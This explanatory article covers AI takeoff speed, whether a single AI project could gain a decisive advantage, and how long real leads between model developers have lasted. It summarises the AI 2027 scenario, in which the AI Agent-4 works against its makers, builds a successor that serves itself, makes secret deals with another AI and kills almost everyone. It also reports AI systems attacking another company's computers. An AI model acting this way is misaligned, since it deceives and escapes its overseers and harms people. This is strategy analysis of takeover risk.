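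Christiano and Cotra thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. Computer chips, factories, solar panels, mining equipment and shipping face fewer restrictions and matter more for building AI. Yudkowsky conceded that if AI greatly sped up every stage of chip manufacturing, this would be a more important part of a takeoff than he usually imagined.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected most trends to continue in the near future. Christiano proposed a year of 10% world growth as an early sign that he was right. Yudkowsky said he would count it if the growth was clearly caused by AI and not by something like recovery from a pandemic. By 2026, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, much as Christiano expected, but world output was still growing at only about 3%. That combination fits easily with Yudkowsky's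 view, and it also fits with Christiano's if the acceleration is still to come.

A few months after the debate, they did make a bet about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win was slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how quickly AI can improve, but it doesn't support the idea that one project would be far ahead, because two companies reached the standard in the same month.

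Readers of the debate moved somewhat towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Christiano's test would be met fell by about 4 percentage points, to 69%. In a simple survey, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky).

Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be gradual. In an online discussion, he gave about a 30% chance that economic output would double in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period, and 10% to 20% for the more extreme scenario Yudkowsky imagines. He considered several other strange outcomes about as likely as Yudkowsky's scenario, including a singleton that stops economic growth before output ever doubles in four years.

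His confidence also depends on when AI arrives. Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if the takeoff began in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that a takeoff that early would violate some of his important assumptions, and he wouldn't trust the prediction much in that case. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because the industry would have had no time to try the obvious improvements before someone invested hugely in them.

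### Problems with measuring output

Christiano originally chose the gap between four years and one year so that a fast takeoff would be faster than anything in history. AI Impacts tested this with estimates of world output going back to prehistoric times. Its researchers checked whether the economy had always completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less before it first doubled in *n* years. They found two exceptions, both around the start of farming.

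Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the precedents, but suspected that better data would make those jumps look smoother. The early figures are weak evidence either way, because they combine different researchers' guesses about population with an assumption that output per person stayed about the same. Still, the exceptions mean that a takeoff could be "fast" by his definition without breaking every historical pattern.

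Large differences in technology can also produce only small differences in measured output. In a made-up example, a basket of goods contains $1 of food and $1 of computing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and food stays at $1, the basket's price falls from $2 to $1.10, so the same money buys 82% more baskets. If computing becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the same money buys almost 100% more. The second price drop is a thousand times larger but adds only about 18 percentage points, because food by then accounts for nearly all the cost.

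The test could even be met for reasons that have little to do with AI's power. Yudkowsky imagined a language model that persuades voters to accept open borders and allow far more housing, and these changes double world output in four years. A much more powerful AI could then arrive suddenly, and Christiano's prediction would still be correct.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that the most important events may not affect output until it is too late. He argues that the point of no return, after which people can do little to prevent a disaster caused by AI, could come well before or well after output accelerates, and will probably come before. An AI could gain control of computer systems or influence governments while ordinary businesses were still deciding how to use it. If so, people who wait for a four-year doubling as a warning may already have lost control by the time it comes.

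Christiano calls one version of this possibility coherent but unlikely. AI could replace human AI researchers before it has done much in the physical economy. The software would then improve too quickly for factories and power stations to keep up.

A simpler problem is that the test doesn't measure how many winners a takeoff produces. If ten laboratories built superintelligent AI in the same month, while world output was still growing at 3% a year, and output then doubled within a year, Christiano would have to call the takeoff fast even though no laboratory was ahead. He would have to call it slow if a single company's AI doubled world output in four years before growth sped up further, although that company might own most of the economy by the end.

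### What follows for safety work

If takeoff is gradual, people will have some warning. They can test systems slightly below human level, see how their safety methods fail, and persuade governments to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* infers that people who expect a gradual takeoff should put more effort into shaping what companies and governments do, and less into solving every technical problem in advance. A fast takeoff would leave only the one chance that Yudkowsky describes, but the project that got there first could use its safety methods without persuading many competitors.

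Christiano doesn't think a gradual takeoff makes AI safe. It might last only a few years, with the world changing so quickly that people could easily make serious mistakes. He told Yudkowsky that the risk from misaligned AI was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". Creating powerful competitors with goals different from ours is dangerous whether they arrive suddenly or over several years. A fast takeoff mainly increases the value of preparing early.

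Yudkowsky doubted that people would use the warning well. Governments had months to respond to Covid-19 and still didn't try many obvious measures, such as building more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed. He also thought that if a weak AI avoided actions its developers disliked, they would probably be pleased, even if the AI was only learning what they could detect.

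Some readers of Christiano's essay thought that a gradual takeoff might be harder to survive than a fast one. Making an AI safe probably means giving up some of its ability. In a fast takeoff, the first safe superintelligence would face only humans, so even with reduced ability it might still be able to prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. In a gradual takeoff, several superintelligences might already be competing, some with goals hostile to ours. A safe system would have to keep up with them despite having safety limits that they lacked.

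A gradual takeoff would also make plans go out of date. A laboratory might design a safety strategy for one balance of power, but other AI systems could change that balance before the laboratory was able to act. Simpler systems could cause a catastrophe before superintelligence arrived, and a laboratory that prevented this would still have to deal with superintelligence.

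## How a gradual takeoff could still produce one winner

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy before any superintelligence exists, so he thinks no single project is likely to dominate. In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the premise but disputed the conclusion. He had heard Christiano say that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even in that world, Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project, or one AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

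The 30% estimate is for having the option to take over the world, whether or not anyone uses it. Kokotajlo worried mainly about an AI with its own goals taking over from inside the leading project. A project whose AI obeyed it might use its power more modestly, for example to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

### Thirty years of technology in three

Kokotajlo begins his argument with military history. He uses Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have been at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is Germany in 1939, which he thinks could have beaten every country of 1910 combined. Another is the iron-hulled steamship, which made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

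If a 30-year lead was enough at the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead should be enough at 10 times that pace, and a lead of 0.3 years (under four months) at 100 times. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

One critic disputed the historical claim, arguing that the Germany of 1939 would have lost in 1910 because nobody then produced enough fuel and steel to keep its army moving. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out and rebuilt them from there. The critic also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite an enormous technological advantage over its opponents from 2001 onwards.

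The examples also involve great powers, which already had a large share of the world's industry. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo responded with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's people and wealth and ruled the region about three years later. But Cortés won largely with the armies of the Aztecs' local enemies, so his success is evidence that a small group can take control of other people's resources, not that it can outproduce them.

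### How a leader could hoard

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to show that a leader doesn't need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. It can use its own secrets and everything anyone has published.

Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year, each of nine rivals makes 10, and everyone publishes half. After a year there are 51 public discoveries. Each project can also use its own unpublished discoveries, so the leader has 57 and each rival has 56. The rivals made 90 discoveries between them, but none has caught up with the leader, and the gap grows by one discovery a year. It grows faster if having more discoveries also speeds up a project's research.

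To build a long lead this way, a project has to keep its secrets and fund itself without selling them. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because the people involved would still be working in ordinary companies and governments. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to make a bomb. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaked far more than a single AI project would.

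Christiano thought rivals would outspend a project that kept its technology secret. In a fast-growing economy, companies that sell their technology can reinvest the profits, while a project that relies on existing wealth falls behind. If rivals start with the same budget as the project and double it every year, a project whose budget stays fixed will have an eighth as much as each rival after three years. Kokotajlo found this argument fairly persuasive, but there are ways around the problem. A company can sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A government could also tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano's doubts were about companies, and he agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

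Kokotajlo ended with a scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks and sales reduce the lead to six months, but he says that by then six months is like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress 30 to 300 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times, six months is like only 5 to 50 years, so he must be assuming that progress has sped up threefold again. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

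### The mistake in the argument

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious problem. He explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with one measured in clock time.

Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that the second project lacks, and the second project gains 30 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the second project gains 300 ideas a year, and a lead of 90 ideas shrinks to less than four months. The leader would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo's model showed that a lead could grow when measured in ideas, but his argument depended on the lead lasting when measured in years.

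He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research is like a strong wind that provides most of both cars' acceleration. The distance between them then grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks greatly. Bostrom's argument depends on the same difference between a lead fixed in time and a lead fixed in progress.

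Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong. He concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. In the discussion below the review, he added that correcting the argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because a decisive advantage becomes less likely as more projects share in the takeoff.

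He didn't give a new probability to replace the 30%. He still believed that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks as technology speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than it had been in the past, because spying might not speed up as much as research. He thought a corporation that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain a decisive advantage. That figure is a guess, but the corrected argument needs a leader that does much of the world's research itself and keeps the results.

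Kokotajlo also said that he and Christiano may have been imagining different things. He imagined a corporation gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, not by fighting a war against it. AI systems would probably have taken control of the corporation first.

### What the followers can do

A project far ahead in AI would still have to deal with rivals who have money, computers and armies, and those rivals could combine. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, because AI progress comes largely from a few talented people talking face to face, which is harder to share than ordinary goods. A large coalition would also contain many people who might leak its research to the leader. He expected two or three alliances of almost equal strength, which would be a multipolar outcome. He added that a successful coalition is just another project, so it could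 become the single winner.

Christiano thought AI progress would depend more on computing power, energy and data, and followers may have more of these than the leader. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a leading American company, "OpenBrain", has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. Other American companies have about 50% between them, and China has 10%. The other American companies could outmatch OpenBrain if they worked together. Instead they ask for regulations to slow it down, but by then OpenBrain has the president's support. In one of the scenario's two endings, the government has these companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Followers in the same country as the leader may therefore end up adding to its lead.

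**Nuclear weapons** protect followers in other countries. A country decades behind in AI can still threaten terrible damage unless the leader can destroy or intercept nearly all its weapons. If the follower has ten missile submarines at sea and the leader has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35%. Even with a 99% chance for each, the leader has about a 10% chance of missing at least one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors suggest that a superintelligent AI might design undersea drones to follow every submarine, but they think it would need perhaps a few thousand of them. The design wouldn't weaken deterrence until someone had built the drones. An AI might instead manipulate the government that controls the weapons.

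Sabotage could stop a leader from becoming the sole winner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals can disable its project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as bombing its data centres. States that expect this response have little reason to try.

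Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* why a follower might take such a risk. If the United States were going to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as attacking American data centres. If both sides saw this coming, they might make a deal instead.

Sabotage can protect the followers only if they know how close the leader is and their attacks work, and neither is certain. The leader also has better AI hackers, so cyberattacks may help the leader more than the followers. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American attacks and the precautions they force on China slow the Chinese project by 25% in December 2027 and 40% two months later. An earlier American attempt does little damage because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside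 networks. Bombing a data centre can be done with less advanced AI, but could start a war.

Factories take time to build, which gives followers longer to respond. Alexander describes a takeoff of about a year in which AI improves mainly through better software. It ends with a data centre full of superintelligent AI in a world that has otherwise barely changed. The AI then has to get machines built. His best precedent is Willow Run, the American bomber factory of the Second World War, which was producing a bomber an hour three years after the government asked Ford to build it. The scenario assumes that superintelligent AI could make a similar change in one year, though Alexander is sceptical.

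The scenario's robot figures show how much time this might give the followers. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, planners expect a million robots a month by the middle of 2028. At that rate, it would take about 14 years to match the American workforce of roughly 170 million, or almost four years if production doubled every year. A leader that needed that many robots would have to keep its rivals from interfering for the whole period.

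### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate the others without attacking them. In 2025, Forethought, a research group in Oxford, examined whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world after developing AI that can replace human workers. This depends heavily on whether growth keeps accelerating.

A country with a quarter of world output might start its takeoff a year before everyone else. If output doubles every year, the head start doubles the country's size relative to the others, so its share rises to 40% and stays there. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the simplest version of Christiano's curve, the country's share keeps rising. When the country is *t* years from the point where the formula gives infinite output, the head start has multiplied the country's size relative to the others by (*t* + 1)/*t*.

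| How output grows | When the country passes half of world output | When it passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year everywhere, with a one-year head start for the leader | Never | Never |
| First doubling takes four years and each later one half as long, with the same head start | After seven and a half years | Two weeks before the eight-year limit |
| 50% a year in the leading country and 25% elsewhere | After six years | After 18 years |

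These calculations are only illustrative, but they show how fast the leading country's economy would have to grow for the argument to work. In the accelerating case, the country passes half of world output when its economy is 16 times its original size and will double again in three months. To reach 90%, its economy has to be about 200 times its original size, and the next doubling takes only a week. Software might improve that fast, but it is much harder to imagine mines and power stations expanding at that rate. If the others cut the head start to three months, the leader passes half only about six weeks before the limit.

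The bottom row uses growth rates that Alexander suggests for a country that automates fully and one that does so half-heartedly. He says delaying for more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, though, the slower country shrinks by only about 17% relative to the faster one with each year of delay, so it would have several years to notice and change its policy. The larger danger is that something stops it from catching up, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips.

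Even half of world output might not be enough to defeat rivals with nuclear weapons. But a commenter on Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested treating half as an upper limit on what a leader would need, since anyone with that much could probably win by ordinary military force and might need much less with superhuman persuasion or new weapons. Peaceful growth also gives rivals less reason to attack. No single year of faster growth clearly justifies bombing a data centre, and by the time the threat is obvious, the leader may be too strong to stop.

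### The lead assumed in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a detailed guess about how an AI takeoff might happen. Its takeoff is much faster than the one in Kokotajlo's 2019 essay. AI takes over all coding at OpenBrain, a fictional company, in March 2027, and in the race ending the company has superintelligence by December. AI has not transformed the physical economy by then, so Christiano would probably call this a fast takeoff.

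OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The main Chinese project, DeepCent, is about six months behind in 2026. The supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) keeps the gap at about six months until early 2027, when Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The spies copy the weights in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours.

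After the theft, OpenBrain makes its weights much harder to steal, but one spy keeps passing on research secrets until August. Dean thinks secrets are harder to protect than weights because an employee can memorise them. He estimates that a spy could do serious damage with about one kilobyte of text a month, while a stolen model might be two terabytes, about two billion times as much.

By August 2027, DeepCent is only two months behind. But OpenBrain's AI systems speed up its research on better algorithms by a factor of 25, compared with 10 at DeepCent. In two months, OpenBrain can do research that would take about four years without AI help, and DeepCent would need five months to do the same. In the race ending, the gap has widened to three months by November.

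The small lead matters most in October, when a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that seems to be working against its makers. The members who want to continue argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings:

- **Race:** The committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's own interests. The United States and China build up their weapons until their AI systems propose a peace deal, in which a jointly designed AI replaces both. The new AI secretly serves the two AI systems that made the deal, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.
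- **Slowdown:** The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain loses its lead while it builds a safer AI. The government then has other American companies sell it their computing power, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. OpenBrain pulls ahead again. The American and Chinese AI systems make a secret deal that gives the stronger American side most of the resources in space. In 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup, and countries start joining a world government under American control.

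By Bostrom's rule, a two-month lead in a nine-month takeoff should leave room for two projects, and both endings do have two superintelligent AIs. A single power still emerges because the two AIs make a deal and build a third to enforce it. This resembles Bostrom's treaty route to a singleton more than a race the leader wins outright.

The race ending depends most on the theft. If DeepCent had still been six months behind in October, OpenBrain could have spent a few months replacing Agent-4 and probably stayed ahead. The slowdown ending depends more on the government's decision to give OpenBrain more computers than on the company's original lead, which it loses. In both endings, later events also depend on how quickly the AI systems can build an industrial base and whether they can make binding agreements with each other.

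The assumed length of the takeoff is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A two-month lead would cover most of a ten-week takeoff but would hardly matter in a five-year one, when the followers would have time to build factories, form alliances and negotiate.

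The same team has since proposed deliberately slowing the takeoff. Rodriguez and Cox describe its follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade spent on alignment and on spreading the technology's power widely. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, said development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year. Under the recommended deal, several companies in several countries would advance slowly together, which would keep any one of them from getting far ahead. The deal would also need inspectors with the power to stop a government or company that cheated.

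## How long AI leads have lasted

The fictional leader in *AI 2027* starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. Judging by released models, the leading American companies have mostly been closer together than that, while Chinese developers have usually been several months behind. These gaps help show whether an advance stays inside the project that made it. Their main weakness is that they leave out unreleased work.

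### First place among released models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it worked out which model had the highest score at each point since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. These models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of these leads was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

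These figures make the race look more open than it was, because Epoch counts models and not companies. OpenAI's o1 took first place from another OpenAI model, o1-mini, and the two together led for 194 days. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also had the top model from June 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead.

OpenAI's margins were often tiny, though. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored within 0.3 points of each other. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and either score could easily be wrong by several points. Epoch counts a change of leader however small the margin, and it recalculates old scores as it adds new tests. In a slightly earlier version of the scores, Google led for two weeks in February and March 2026.

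For the number of winners, it matters more how long rivals take to pass a company's best model. Epoch's scores give these delays:

| OpenAI model | Release | First rival to pass it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |

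No rival had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by June, although Fable 5 came close 47 days after GPT-5.5 Pro's release. By Bostrom's rule, a project with a lead of two to three and a half months could finish its takeoff alone only if the takeoff were shorter than the lead.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights for anyone to run or modify. Once an open-weight model matches an older closed one, the older model's abilities are available to everybody.

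Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model in the world from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

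"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the delay grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

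*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills. The strongest open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025.

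AISI therefore put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It trusts the network result less, because it has only a few such networks. It also warns against applying the estimate to other skills or assuming that open-weight developers will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

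Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so these delays overlap with the gap between China and the United States. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reached similar results with its own tests. It estimated that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the American leaders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Six to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability between American and Chinese models in mid-2026.

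The gap looks much smaller on some tests than on others. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Edwards and Emberson also think that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers put more effort into raising public scores.

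Reports that China has almost caught up often measure the gap in test scores rather than time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3%, the lowest on record. Such a gap could still take months to close, especially on tests where most good models already score near the maximum.

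The gap also depends on the skill. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites. A week after the release, British and American government testers published much weaker results for hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so with 20 of the flaws on average. Hacking ability would be much more useful than web design to a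 project trying to disable its rivals.

The national gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from autumn 2026, suggests the gap could grow to nine months. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai had reportedly delayed its releases as a result. On the Intelligence Index, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Part of that 18-point difference comes from tests newly added to the index, on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

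The Decoder questioned CAISI's earlier claim that the United States was pulling away. It pointed out that the Intelligence Index showed a roughly constant gap, and it suspected that CAISI had a political agenda. But British testers and private groups have also found Chinese models several months behind, so the evidence for a gap doesn't depend on CAISI's figures.

### How advances reach rivals

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. The second figure is rough because it requires guessing what Chinese companies would have done with no American lead to follow.

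Published research is the easiest source for rivals to use. A paper or blog post can describe a promising method, and even a vague announcement can show that something works, which saves rivals from running failed experiments. Open-weight developers go further and release the finished model. Chinese companies have been especially open with their models, so American companies can study and use their work too. The largest American developers now publish less about their methods, which has probably made published research less useful to rivals.

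People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. A researcher who has worked on a successful model can remember much of what its developers tried, including what failed, without taking any files. Ideas spread, too, when researchers from different companies talk at parties in San Francisco. This may be one reason leads between American companies last weeks while the gap with China lasts months. But it isn't a barrier to China in the long run. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more and more of them are staying there to work.

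Rivals can also buy training material from the same suppliers. Developers train models on specialised datasets and on simulated tasks that reward success. A follower that trains on the same material can get similar benefits for less money, because the leader has already found out which material is useful.

Another method is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best answers from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress.

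The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was much better at general programming than at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer who collected Fable's answers would get very few examples of that skill. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. If the explanation is correct, a leader can sell access to a model while keeping some of its most dangerous abilities from spreading. Companies can also make distillation harder by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning.

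Theft of weights or training secrets could close a gap faster than any of these methods, as in the *AI 2027* scenario. Public evidence doesn't show how much theft has helped the followers so far, since successful thieves have good reason to hide it.

### Cheap imitation and expensive leadership

Followers can usually match an old model with much less computing power than its developer needed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 21 trillion trillion calculations to train the original GPT-4. In December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with less than a sixth as many. In April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it with about a seventh of the calculations, although Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. The estimates also leave out the experiments developers run before the main training.

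But matching the previous leader is easier than reaching first place. DeepSeek's V4 Pro caught up with an OpenAI model from the previous August, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the day before V4 Pro came out and was already more than eight points ahead again.

Leaders have far more money and equipment to help them stay ahead. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures exclude government spending, so the ratio for total investment may be smaller.

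Rivals can copy a training method in weeks but not a data centre, and only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the front. This is good evidence for expecting few winners, but it doesn't show that there will be only one. Several American companies share the computing power in the national total, and each has investors who want it to catch up with the others.

So far, the American advantage in computers has also produced a surprisingly short lead. One reason is that each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step needed ten times as much, a 16-to-1 advantage would be worth only about 1.2 steps. Followers also learn from the leaders, as the DeepSeek examples suggest. A computing advantage could matter more if AI systems did most of the research, because a company's computers would then determine how many researchers it had.

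Competition from cheap models also makes it harder for a leader to earn money from a small advantage. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test by Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI, in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 for the job, Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna cost $4.35. A startup called Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, though its founder said he would use Anthropic's models if cost were not a problem. Customers will still pay a leader for work that other models can't do, but only until a cheaper model can do it well enough.

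### What companies keep to themselves

Public scores show when a company released a model, which may be long after it finished building it. This delay hides a lead only when the leader waits longer than its rivals to release its models. Suppose the leader tests a model in secret for six months and a rival tests an equally good one for a month. If both are released on the same day, they look tied, but the leader was five months ahead. If both companies wait equally long, the public scores show the right gap, even though every model on the list is out of date.

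American companies hold back some of their best work. Epoch AI says they do this for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag may be too low as a result. Its data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind, the AI co-mathematician, for which it has no overall score. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced with a model that was still unavailable to the public. OpenAI warned that some might contain errors, but the work suggests that its researchers had a much stronger mathematical assistant than its customers did.

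A company can also release a model with some abilities restricted. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, giving only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities. Such restrictions also affect tests of older models. For their comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI used versions of the American models without the usual safety filters. Someone with access only to the public versions would have underestimated the gap and had trouble copying the missing abilities.

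Chinese companies may be hiding progress as well. Carlos Perez, a director at the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that Chinese developers have models that outsiders can't examine, so the true gap may be smaller than it seems. It isn't clear which country's companies are holding back more, but American companies have shown more evidence of strong unreleased systems.

Delaying a release can help the leader stay ahead. ChinaTalk considers a scenario in which American companies hold each model for an extra six months before release. Chinese companies would then wait six months longer for new models to learn from, which could offset most of the Americans' apparent loss. The American companies could keep improving their private models during the delay, so their real lead might grow while the two countries' public models looked more evenly matched.

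When a leader pauses training, it stops improving while its rivals continue. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its AI systems attacked another company's computers, and in September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Two weeks is a quarter of the 56 days that Anthropic needed to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, but only about one thirteenth of a six-month lead over China.

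Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have all supported some kind of slowdown, but El Financiero reports that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems willing to accept one. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. This gives people who want a slowdown a reason to widen the lead first. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

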